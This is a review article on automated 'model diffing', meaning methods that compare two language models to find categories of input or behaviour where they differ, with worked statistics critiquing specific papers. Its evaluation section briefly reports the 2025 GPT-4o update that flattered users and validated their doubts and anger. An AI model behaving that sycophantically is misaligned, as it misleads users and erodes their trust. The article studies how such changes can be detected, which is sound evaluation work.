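# Automated discovery of behavioural differences between language models

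## What these searches look for and how they proceed

Automated discovery of behavioural differences is a family of methods for comparing two language models without deciding in advance what to test. The models, A and B, may come from rival developers, or B may be a modified version of A. A search method takes both models' responses to the same inputs (the prompt set), generates many candidate descriptions of where or how the models differ, measures the difference each one describes, and reports the largest. Developers can use the results to review an update before release, and users can use them to choose a model for a particular job.

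The need for such a search comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose A and B both answer 200 prompts, 100 on coding and 100 on writing, and a person picks the better answer each time. A wins 60 of the coding prompts and 40 of the writing prompts. That makes 100 wins out of 200, so the models tie at 50%, although a programmer should prefer A and a copywriter should prefer B. For categories that do not overlap, the overall gap is a weighted sum:

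overall gap = Σ (share of prompts in category *c*) × (gap in category *c*)

In the example this is 0.5 × (+20 points) + 0.5 × (−20 points) = 0. The weights depend only on the prompt set. With the same models but 150 coding prompts and 50 writing prompts, A would win 90 + 20 = 110 of 200, or 55%.

A category here is any group of inputs, defined by a description or a rule, on which someone compares the two models. Results within a category can differ from the overall result. *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis* (Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined human votes between two chatbots, LLaMA 3-70B and Claude 3 Opus. Voters preferred LLaMA 52% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when the prompt asked for help making a text more professional.

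### Why fixed benchmarks miss some differences

These searches look for differences in categories that nobody thought to list beforehand. Someone who already has categories such as "coding" and "writing" in mind can split the scores by category without a search. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that such a test can detect only what its designers built it to measure. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares the problem to reviewing a software update, where programmers use a "diff" program to see which lines changed instead of rereading a million lines of code. Much of this work is therefore called "model diffing".

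Testing every possible category is impractical. Ten attributes with five possible values each give about 60 million combinations (each attribute takes one of its values or stays unspecified), and most would match too few prompts to measure anything. Someone must also know the attributes in advance. For image classifiers, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, list age group, pose, background and lighting as possible causes of failure, and consider it extremely difficult to anticipate them all. Open-ended conversation has at least as many attributes to anticipate.

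OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy evaluation.

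OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not measured it before launch. Anthropic suggests that an automated comparison with the previous version might have flagged the change. This is plausible, but nobody ran that comparison at the time.

### Differences in performance and differences in behaviour

A search can look for differences in performance or in behaviour. Two models differ in performance when one does better than the other on some category of input, so finding these differences requires a score for every prompt. They differ in behaviour when they respond differently in tone, format, length or readiness to refuse, whether or not either response is better. Finding these differences requires a description of the response and a way to decide whether the description fits.

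| Measure | Record for each prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right or wrong, for each model | A's accuracy minus B's within a category |
| Human preference | The answer a person prefers | A's share of wins within a category |
| Probability of a text | The probability each model gives to the words of an existing text | The typical gap within a group of words |
| Behaviour | Presence of a property in each response, or a count such as its length | How much more often, or how much more, one model shows it |

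Searches can compare models by correctness in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. For open questions, they can use preferences, but the results then reflect the tastes of whoever votes. Comparing the probabilities that models assign to text requires neither an answer key nor voters. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses these probabilities to compare models word by word.

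Some behavioural differences are easy to count once someone has thought of them. Kempf and colleagues compared a small open model with a version further trained on risky financial advice. One of their search methods produced the hypothesis that the modified model wrote much shorter responses, and a direct count confirmed it. The modified model's responses averaged 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 496 for the original. They also found that the share of responses containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Refusals are harder to count because a model can decline in many different words, and tone is harder still.

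The two kinds of difference can also lead to opposite conclusions about a model. In the GPT-4o case, users in the trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. A search that scored only preference could well have reported the sycophantic version as an improvement. A search for behavioural differences might at least have found that the new model agreed with users more often, and a person would then have had to decide whether that was welcome.

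### From one model's errors to a comparison of two

These methods grew out of slice finding, the search for subgroups of data (slices) on which a single model fails. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a system for data in tables. In one example, a model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss, an error score on which lower is better, was 0.35 over all 30,000 records, but 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the 400 or so people with doctorates. Slice Finder searches through combinations such as "country = Germany and gender = male" and gives priority to slices that are large and simple to state. It tests statistically whether each slice's excess loss could be chance, and also checks whether the excess is big enough to matter.

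That works when the data come with columns, but images and free text don't, so later methods used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text or an image. Similar items tend to get similar lists, so these methods can treat each item as a point in space and look for regions where errors are concentrated. They usually do this by clustering, in which an algorithm sorts the points into groups of near neighbours without using labels.

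*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced George, a method that clusters the internal activity of the classifier under test. Its motivating case was a chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Drains are a common treatment for the condition, so the model was failing on the untreated patients, who matter most. There is reason to expect clustering to help, because a classifier's prediction is a fixed function of its internal features. If it errs more on one subgroup than on another, the two must differ somewhere in those features. Standard clustering algorithms still often missed small groups, which frequently had the worst performance, and Sohoni and colleagues had to split the data more finely to recover them. The subgroups are also not guaranteed to differ in an embedding from a third model, which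 a comparison must use when it has access only to the two models' responses.

The Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, looks for the one connected region with the highest average loss, subject to a minimum size, rather than dividing up the whole space. On Amazon reviews, the first region it returned for a popular sentiment classifier consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative because it had been trained only on English. Listing the individual reviews with the highest loss was much less useful, because almost all of them had star ratings that contradicted their text. Individual errors often reflect bad labels, so only a group of errors with something in common suggests a weakness in the model.

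Someone still had to look at each group and work out what its members shared. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated that step with embeddings that place inputs and written phrases in the same space, so that a phrase near a group can serve as its description. The paper also introduced 1,235 test cases with known slices, meaning groups of inputs on which a model does poorly. Domino recovered 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of cases. The tests used images, medical scans and brain recordings, so the figures do not carry over directly to language models, but the high miss rate does suggest that an empty search result is weak evidence that a model has no weaknesses.

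Chung and colleagues (2018) described extending the search from one model to two as straightforward. They replace the model's loss on each example with the second model's loss minus the first's, then run the same search. *Zeno* (2023) is more manual. Users define the slices, and the software warns them when performance on a slice declines from one model to the next. Losses are harder to compute for language models, because a free-form response usually has no single correct version to measure against. Tjuatja and Neubig give this as a reason to compare models rather than look for one model's errors. It is often easier to decide which of two responses is better, or more formal, than whether either is wrong.

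Engineers still use slices to check updates. *CASPER* (2026) ranks slices of test inputs so that engineers can first inspect those where a change of model or prompt has probably made results worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps the old model unless there is strong enough evidence that the new one is not too much worse on any slice. Discovery methods are one way to produce the list of slices that this procedure needs in advance.

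### The common loop

Most of the methods for comparing two language models share a procedure, although they differ a good deal in how they carry out the second step:

1. Give both models the same prompt set and collect the paired responses or scores.
2. Propose many categories of input, or many hypotheses about the responses.
3. Score each proposal by the gap between the models.
4. Rank the proposals and keep those with the largest gaps.
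5. Check the survivors on held-out data, meaning prompts and responses that played no part in the search.

A hypothesis here is a testable sentence, such as "model A uses tables more often than model B". It is only a candidate difference until it passes the fifth step.

A typical run is that of Kempf and colleagues, who gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and had a third language model describe how each pair of responses differed. They then embedded the descriptions, clustered similar ones together, and had a language model condense each cluster into one hypothesis. Each hypothesis named the model to which most descriptions in its cluster attributed the behaviour. They tested the hypotheses on 500 fresh prompts with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a description applies to a given text. Here the judge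 read both responses and decided whether the behaviour applied more strongly to A, to B or to neither.

Judges make these searches practical, since a team of people couldn't read hundreds of responses for each of a hundred hypotheses. But judges make mistakes. When Sobhani and colleagues had people repeat 200 of their judge's decisions about whether a prompt belonged to a category, the people agreed with the judge 83% of the time. For features that can be counted, such as tables or response length, a simple count is safer than a judge.

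Proposals can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features. An embedding is dense, meaning that nearly all of its numbers are non-zero, and no single number means much. The first half of the SAE turns the embedding into a much longer list, perhaps thousands of entries, of which only a few may be non-zero. The second half rebuilds the embedding from that list. As training reduces the rebuilding error under this limit, many entries come to correspond to something a person can name, such as a question or a line of computer code. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts how often each feature appears in different models' responses to the same prompts, and takes the features with the largest gaps as candidates.

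A crosscoder applies the same idea to the internal activity of two models at once, and sorts features into those the models share and those only one has. One comparison can return thousands of features, and Anthropic says that perhaps a small fraction of them correspond to meaningful risks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore presents the method as a first step that must be followed by rigorous validation.

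The fifth step is necessary because a search selects candidates with large gaps, and some gaps are large by chance. The data used to rank the candidates therefore cannot independently test that ranking. Sobhani and colleagues used 30% of their human votes to generate and select categories and the other 70% to measure them. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* describes the same problem in model selection, where a confidence statement that holds for one model named beforehand can fail after a search over many models on the same data.

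The p-value of a gap on held-out data is the probability that two equal models would produce a gap at least as large. If A wins 12 of 20 coding prompts, the p-value is about 0.50. At the same 60% win rate, it falls to about 0.06 with 100 prompts, just above the customary threshold of 0.05, and to below one in a billion with 1,000. A p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, and a very small one can accompany a difference too slight to matter. The 0.05 threshold assumes a single test, so a search that checks many hypotheses needs to correct for their number.

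## Searching for categories of input on which one model does better

Sobhani and colleagues compared LLaMA 3-70B with Claude 3 Opus using their own system, ASICS (Automated System Input Categorization Scheme). ASICS takes a set of prompts, each marked 1 if the model under study answered correctly or won the vote, and 0 if it did not. It returns short descriptions of the kinds of prompt on which that model scored unusually high or low. Other systems group prompts by the skill they require, or by rules over measurable features of a task. The choice of grouping method affects how small a category can be, how many resources the search needs and how far a reader can trust the labels.

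### Proposing and filtering categories

ASICS begins with a language model that reads the prompts in batches of 50 or 60 and lists the tasks they share. For each category it writes a title, a description and two short examples. The instructions require specific descriptions and list some vague ones to avoid, such as "Complex Question Mishandling". In some runs it received only prompts on which the model under study had done badly. What those prompts have in common may be just as common among prompts that model handled well, so a category proposed at this stage is only a guess about what to measure.

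The system then removes near-duplicate categories. It computes an embedding of each category's title and drops a category whose title is too similar to another's. It measures similarity by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The cut-off in the LLaMA–Claude comparison was 0.82.

ASICS then checks whether each category is clear enough to apply. Sobhani and colleagues call this step the falsifier, which is a little misleading because it does not test whether the models differ. A language model tries to decide whether each of 20 prompts fits the category, and ASICS drops the category if the model cannot decide on two or more of them. They give "Synthesizing Knowledge from Hypothetical Constructs or Abstract Scenarios" as an example of a vague proposal, since it is unclear what counts as an abstract scenario.

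Finally, a language model decides whether each prompt belongs to each remaining category. A category's score is the share of its prompts that the model under study got right or won. ASICS discards categories whose score is close to the model's overall score. In one run on 1,000 preference prompts, the proposer produced 128 categories. The falsifier left 67, and removing duplicates and categories that scored close to the overall score left 7.

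A language model can apply a category differently from a person even when its confidence is high, so Sobhani and colleagues compared the model's choices with human judgments. Crowd workers saw a category and two prompts, only one of which Claude 3 Opus had placed in the category, and picked the better match. The majority agreed with Claude on 92% of 321 pairs of chat prompts and 85% of 100 pairs of mathematics questions. Three volunteers from an engineering school repeated the exercise on nine mathematics categories and agreed with Claude 92% of the time.

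The scorer judges one prompt at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, so the 83% agreement on single prompts is the more relevant figure. Claude had placed half of those prompts in the category. If the disagreements were spread evenly across both halves, people would reject about one in six of the prompts in a typical category. If the models also did equally well on the rejected prompts, a true gap of 18 points would be measured as about 15. The scorer is not shown which model won, so its mistakes should mostly reduce the measured differences rather than create false ones.

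The paper is inconsistent about which model did the scoring in the LLaMA–Claude comparison. According to the results section, Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed every step, but according to the limitations section, Claude 3 Opus did the scoring in all experiments. The checks tested Opus, so if Sonnet did the scoring, the agreement figures are only indirect evidence about Sonnet.

### Results with human preferences

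The comparison used 770 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two models' responses. In the 30% set aside for the search, a category was kept if it had more than 16 prompts, LLaMA's share of wins in it differed from its overall share by more than 10 percentage points, and the language model was uncertain about fewer than 10% of prompts. These filters are loose, since a 10-point gap on 17 prompts often arises by chance.

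Sobhani and colleagues selected five categories to test on the 537 held-out votes. The correction for multiple tests had to cover only these five, so they divided the 0.05 significance threshold by five to get 0.01.

| Category | LLaMA's share of wins | Difference from its overall 52.45% | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Communication Improvement | 35.4% | −17.0 points | Yes |
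| Fictional Universe Knowledge Retrieval | 40.6% | −11.8 points | No |
| Joke or Humor Generation | 45.0% | −7.5 points | No |
| Logical Reasoning and Deduction | 46.9% | −5.6 points | No |
| Psychological Insight Provision | 60.4% | +8.0 points | No |

The differences here come from subtracting the published scores. Sobhani and colleagues print differences of 17.9 points for communication and 9.0 points for psychological insight, which do not match their scores.

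The models differed by more than 10 points in all five categories on the selection votes, but in only two on the fresh votes. The paper's abstract describes LLaMA as weaker at humour and "better at providing psychological insights", but neither result was statistically significant, as the results section acknowledges for psychological insight. The data support only one of the three findings in the abstract.

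Even that one is hard to check, because the paper does not give the number of prompts in each category. A score of 35.42% could be 17 wins out of 48 or 34 out of 96. A plain binomial test against 52.45% gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03 for 48 prompts, which would miss the threshold, and about 0.001 for 96. The test also compares LLaMA's win rate on these prompts with its overall win rate. Someone choosing a model for editing wants to know whether LLaMA wins less than half the time on these prompts, which is slightly harder to show.

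Sobhani and colleagues also tried two methods that need less computation on the same votes. They first fitted a regression to find single words in a prompt that predicted the winner. The strongest words ("meaning", "ten" and "side" for one model, "joke", "episode" and "dog" for the other) formed no pattern they could recognise. They then grouped the prompts by embedding into 20 clusters, the first of which held questions about quantum entanglement, capybaras and a video game character. Neither method produced anything a person could act on, although "joke" loosely matches the humour category.

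### Results in mathematics and code

ASICS compared Claude 1.2, 2.0, 2.1 and 3 Haiku on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The models scored between 87.5% and 90.1% overall. GPT-4 proposed categories based on the questions Claude 1.2 got wrong. This process produced four, including calculations about ages and predictions from a rate of growth. The models scored 10 to 38 points lower in these categories than they did overall.

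Much of that drop may come from how the researchers measured it. Fewer than 100 test questions fitted each category, so they had Claude 3 Opus write 370 more questions and their answers. The category scores draw on these new questions, but the overall scores come from the original test. If the new questions are harder, or some of their answers are wrong, every category will look like a weakness. Comparing the models within a category avoids most of this problem because all four answered the same questions. On growth predictions, Claude 3 Haiku scored 60.7% and Claude 2.1 scored 65.5%, although Haiku was two points ahead overall. Sobhani and colleagues report no significance test for that reversal.

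The code results need more caution because the paper is inconsistent about which models it compared. The introduction says ASICS found categories in BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where LLaMA 3 beats GPT-4. The results section and its table instead compare CodeLlama-70B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The table is more reliable because it contains the actual scores.

GPT-4o leads CodeLlama by 60.5% to 49.1% overall, but CodeLlama is ahead by 39.0% to 37.3% on "Network Operations" and by 41.7% to 39.6% on "Web Scraping and API Interaction". These percentages match 23 correct answers against 22 out of 59, and 20 against 19 out of 48, so CodeLlama probably leads by a single question in each category. The significance tests in the table don't test this lead, because they compare each model with its own overall score. A more defensible reading is that GPT-4o's lead disappears on these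 tasks. If its overall lead had held, it would have solved about seven more network tasks than CodeLlama. Sobhani and colleagues describe no separate evaluation set for this benchmark, so they may have used the same questions to pick the categories and to test them.

### Grouping prompts by the skill they need

ASICS writes descriptions and then looks for prompts that fit. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the prompts and derives descriptions from them. For each prompt, a language model writes a phrase naming the skill it requires, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". EvalTree embeds these phrases and clusters them, choosing the number of clusters, from 2 to 10, according to how compact and well separated they are. It splits each cluster again in the same way until it finds no good split or reaches single prompts. This produces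 a tree with the whole benchmark at the top. A language model then names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

The tree can supply both broad and narrow categories. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of geometry questions that required trigonometry. To decide which level to report, EvalTree uses a binomial test to check whether each branch's score is below a threshold that the user sets. It reports a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. If a model fails at abstract algebra but handles basic arithmetic well, "algebra" is too broad a label, and the search moves down a level. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for multiple testing.

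To compare two models, EvalTree counts wins instead of correct answers. Zeng and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-4o mini to pick the better response. Because such judges can favour whichever response comes first, they ran each comparison in both orders. However, their binomial test wrongly treats the two results for each prompt as independent observations. If a model loses all five prompts in a small branch in both orders, the test records 0 wins out of 10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.001. Counting each prompt once gives 0 out of 5 and a p-value of 0.03.

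When Zeng and colleagues sorted unseen prompts into the tree, models generally scored below the threshold on the weak branches and above it on the strong ones. The same was true for prompts from Chatbot Arena and ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. In a test with ten planted weaknesses, EvalTree recovered them more accurately than two earlier methods for most list lengths.

The labels are less reliable than the scores. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 Chatbot Arena prompts and ranked 64 models on each branch. On a branch labelled as inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts on that branch were toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer a model that complied over one that refused. The difference in votes was real, but anyone who relied on the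 label without reading the prompts would have concluded that GPT-4 was bad at ethical communication.

Skill labels can also come from worked solutions. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) argue that the skills a question requires are often not clear from its wording and become visible only when someone solves it. They had GPT-4o write step-by-step solutions to 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of them combining text and images, and name the skill used in each step at several levels of detail. For example, a step that required recognising a treble clef also counted as symbol identification and visual recognition. This produced about 15 labels per question, so one question can belong to many categories, whereas EvalTree places each question on a single path through its tree. Moayeri and colleagues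 call a group of questions that share a skill a skill-slice.

GPT-4o got some of these questions wrong, so Moayeri and colleagues checked its labels by giving three other models a mixture of real labels and randomly chosen decoys. The models accepted 94.1% of the real labels and few of the decoys, and the rate was about the same whether or not GPT-4o had answered the question correctly. People judged 95.7% of a smaller sample of labels relevant. Using the labels to find questions that required a given skill was also far more reliable than using embeddings of the questions. That may help explain why Sobhani and colleagues learned so little from clustering raw prompts.

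Moayeri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within 0.4% of one another across the whole collection, but that the gaps on individual skills reached about 20%. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. They picked these examples from about 300 slices because the gaps were large, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

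Their best evidence that the gaps are real is that using them to choose a model for each question improved accuracy. They sent each question to the model with the highest accuracy on the relevant skills, calculated from all the other questions. This raised overall accuracy by up to 3.2% over using a single model. If the gaps had been due to chance, it should have brought no gain. They also report that each model's accuracy by skill on the image benchmarks correlated strongly (0.79 or higher) with its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark. This is weaker evidence about differences between models, because the correlation would also be high if some skills were hard for every model.

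A model may also do badly on a slice because of another skill that the same questions require. To check for this, Moayeri and colleagues turned individual solution steps into short questions about one skill, such as naming the notes in a piece of sheet music, and asked each model every question five times. If a model's answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Contradictions were more frequent for skills with low slice accuracy (a correlation of −0.675), so the slices track individual skills fairly well.

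### Rules over task features

For some tasks, a program can record features without using a language model, such as the number of files to change in a coding task or the length of the task's description. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023) used such features to learn where in a dataset the predictions of two simpler models differ. *Where Do Agents Differ?* (ICML 2026) extends the approach to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps.

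It searches for readable rules that pick out tasks on which two configurations perform very differently. One application runs the same coding agent with different underlying models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The other compares kinds of data rather than models, using synthetic and real data from ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. The differences followed clear patterns and could reverse from one group of tasks to another.

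Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, give a precise version of this kind of search for data in tables. Their method, DiffSub, learns rules that combine ranges of several features, such as "age 36 to 63, cholesterol 235 to 500 and maximum heart rate 156 to 193". When two models attempt the same tasks, the quantity that it maximises is:

score of a rule = (share of tasks covered)^γ × (difference between the models) − λ × (dependence on other features)

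The difference can be any measure of how far apart two sets of outcomes are, such as the gap in accuracy for right-or-wrong answers. The exponent γ controls how much the search favours large groups. For example, one rule might cover 25% of tasks with a gap of 40 points, and another 4% with a gap of 80 points. Ignoring the last term, γ = 1 gives them scores of 0.10 and 0.03, so the broad rule ranks first. With γ = 0.25 the scores are 0.28 and 0.36, and the order reverses. The right setting depends on whether the user cares about broad groups, as when choosing a default model, or narrow ones, as when looking for a rare failure.

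The last term penalises groups within which outcomes still depend heavily on the features. Xu and Vreeken need it mainly for populations that differ to begin with, such as men and women in a medical dataset, where a gap in disease rates may be due to a difference in age. Two models that attempt identical tasks are like the two arms of a randomised trial, so uneven task features cannot explain a difference between them. In this case, the penalty mostly favours groups whose tasks are about equally hard.

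Rules are easy to check because a program can decide exactly which tasks satisfy them, but they can only describe features that someone has recorded. For example, a rule based on file counts and description lengths can't express "making text more professional". That would require a language model to label the prompts first.

Such a search would also have few differences to find among the leading coding agents. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark, all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so they can differ only on the other 164. The sets of tasks they solve also overlap more than their scores alone would suggest, which makes large reversals at the top less likely. Reversals may be easier to find between models further apart in ability.

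The same paper found that changing only the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, moved one model's score by as much as 29.8 points, more than the spread among the top thirty entries. The best scaffold also depends on the model. A difference found by comparing leaderboard entries could therefore come from the scaffold rather than the model. Running several models in the same scaffold, as *Where Do Agents Differ?* does, avoids most of this problem, although that scaffold may still suit one model better than another.

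### Category size and cost

| Method | Source of categories | Smallest category in use | Work for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASICS | Descriptions proposed from batches of prompts | 17 prompts in the LLaMA–Claude search | One decision for every pair of prompt and category |
| EvalTree | Clusters of skill phrases | 5 prompts by default | One phrase per prompt and one summary per branch |
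| Skill-slices | Skills named in worked solutions | 100 questions | One full solution per question |
| Rules | Ranges of recorded features | Depends on γ | None if the features already exist |

The number of model decisions grows fastest for ASICS, because its scorer checks every prompt against every category. With 10,000 prompts and 100 categories, that is a million decisions. EvalTree needs 10,000 phrases and fewer than 10,000 summaries, however many categories it reports. Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with TextDiff, which, like ASICS, proposes descriptions and then checks prompts against each one. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree. QualEval, which assigns prompts to a flat list of skills, cost about 8 times as much as EvalTree. The worked solutions used by Moayeri and colleagues are longer than EvalTree's phrases and need a strong model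 to write them, but the team planned to release them, and the same labels can be reused for any model tested on those questions.

ASICS can test any description that a language model can write, and a prompt can belong to several categories at once. In practice, the number of prompts limits which categories it can find. The selection set in the LLaMA–Claude comparison held about 231 prompts, so a category had to cover at least 7% of them to qualify. A kind of request that made up 2% of the prompts would have had about five examples and could not have appeared in the results, however large the gap between the models. EvalTree's default minimum would accept a category that small, but with five prompts, one changed result moves the score by 20 points.

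More prompts ease this problem only if they include the right kinds. Moayeri and colleagues obtained 51% more slices by pooling their 12 benchmarks than by slicing each one separately, because examples of skills that were rare in one benchmark added up across several. Another option is to create the missing inputs. *Differences That Matter* describes AuditDM, which trains a model to write questions and alter images so that the models being compared disagree as much as possible.

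## Searching word by word with the models' own probabilities

ASICS and EvalTree sort whole prompts, so they need a score for every response. BehaviorBox, which Tjuatja and Neubig presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, compares models one word at a time and needs no responses. It runs both models over the same existing text and records the probability each model gave each word, based on the words before it. It then looks for groups of similar words, in similar contexts, to which one model consistently gave a higher probability than the other. One such group was "were" in hypothetical statements, usually after "if you". The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted these better than the base version, which had not been trained as an assistant.

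### From words to features

Tjuatja and Neubig chose words as a compromise between tokens and whole sentences. Tokens are harder for people to interpret, and different models split text into tokens differently. Whole sentences could hide narrow patterns, and it is hard to define what counts as a sentence in computer code. A comma, a quotation mark or a tab can also count as a word.

The method describes each word with 770 numbers. The first 768 are a contextual embedding from Longformer, a language model built for long documents. "Contextual" means that the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. The last two are the probabilities from model A and model B. When a word consists of several tokens, BehaviorBox averages their embeddings and multiplies their probabilities:

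p(word) = P(first token | earlier text) × P(second token | earlier text and first token) × …

If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8, the word gets 0.4.

A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features then learns to rebuild these vectors, with an average of 50 features active per word. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50, and drops any whose activation is weak compared with the strongest. It ignores features that are active on fewer than ten words.

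Most features have nothing to do with a difference between the models, so a filter keeps only those that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The median gap between the two probabilities is more than 0.1.
- The median gap between their natural logarithms is more than 1, which means that one probability is more than about 2.7 times the other.

The second condition is for rare words. If A gives an unusual spelling a probability of 0.004 and B gives it 0.001, the gap is only 0.003, but A's probability is four times as high.

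Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads up to 20 of a feature's words in context, decides whether they have something in common, and writes a label. It then checks the label in response to a second prompt. Tjuatja and Neubig reviewed the results themselves, rewrote inaccurate labels, discarded features with no clear theme, and removed words that did not fit the label.

### Choosing the weight and the filter

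Two probabilities would have little influence among 768 other numbers, and the autoencoder could rebuild the vector quite well without encoding them. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scaled the probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude. They chose 70% after trying five settings on a smaller set of about 8 million words, with probabilities from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

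| Share of magnitude from probabilities | Spread of probabilities within a feature | Spread of embeddings within a feature | Features that never activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 8.59 | 14.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 8.60 | 7.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 8.25 | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 8.44 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 8.65 | 60.5% |

The spread is the average distance between a feature's words and their centre, so a low spread of embeddings means the words are alike in meaning and use. Tjuatja and Neubig describe a trade-off in which putting more weight on the probabilities makes a feature's words favour the same model more consistently, but also makes them less alike in meaning and use. At high settings, the words in a feature may share only a large gap. The table fits this description only roughly, since the embeddings are most tightly grouped at 0.7 rather than at 0.5. The clearest result is the jump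 in unused features above 0.7.

Tjuatja and Neubig first filtered features with a t-test, which checks whether an average gap could plausibly be zero. This let through features on which the supposedly better model was often worse. Suppose that, in a group of 50 words, B is ahead by 0.02 on 30 and A is ahead by 0.5 on the other 20. The average gap is 0.19 in A's favour and a t-test gives a p-value below 0.0001, yet B does better on most of the words. The median gap is 0.02 in B's favour, so this feature fails the first condition of the current filter.

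They set the thresholds by looking at consistency, the share of a feature's words on which the gap has the same sign as the median gap. These thresholds remove most features with consistency below 70%. The filter doesn't account for uncertainty, so a median from 10 words counts as much as one from 50.

### Llama 2 and OLMo 2 compared

Tjuatja and Neubig ran BehaviorBox on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, academic papers, Wikipedia articles and old books from Project Gutenberg. They compared models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. For each model they also calculated perplexity, the usual summary of how well a model predicts a text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For *N* words, that is:

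perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log p(word))

Lower is better. A model that gave every word a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10.

| Models A and B | Perplexity of A and B | Features favouring A | Features favouring B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and Llama 13B | 9.86 and 8.77 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| OLMo 7B and OLMo 13B | 9.80 and 8.76 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 7B and Llama 7B Chat | 9.86 and 13.91 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
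| OLMo 7B and OLMo 7B DPO | 9.80 and 12.76 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Llama 7B and OLMo 7B | 9.86 and 9.80 | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Llama 13B and OLMo 13B | 8.77 and 8.76 | 19 | 17 | 36 |

The larger models did better on unusual styles of writing, such as dialect that spells "would" as "wood", and on some bibliographic formatting. The Chat and DPO versions, which were trained further on human preferences, did better on certain stock phrases and conversational wording. For OLMo, this finding comes from just two features, "so much the" before a comparative and "have a word with".

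The two pairs with the closest perplexity, which compare Llama with OLMo at the same size, had the most features. Two models can therefore have similar average perplexity but different strengths. But the totals exaggerate the variety of these differences, because 14 of the 29 features favouring Llama at 7B and 10 of the 19 at 13B are about tab characters, in contexts such as chapter titles, poetry and dialogue. Llama's advantage on opening quotation marks also appears at both sizes, as does OLMo's on HTML line breaks. This is some evidence that the differences are between the model families and not just these particular models, although both comparisons used the same text.

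The number of features favouring each model is a poor guide to which model predicts text better. Llama 7B Chat has much worse perplexity than the base model, yet 17 of the 26 features favour it. Perplexity averages over all 80 million words, whereas the 26 features cover at most 50 words each, or 1,300 in total. The gaps are also mostly larger for features favouring the base model. Eight of those nine have a median gap above 0.6, while 12 of the 17 favouring Chat have one below 0.2.

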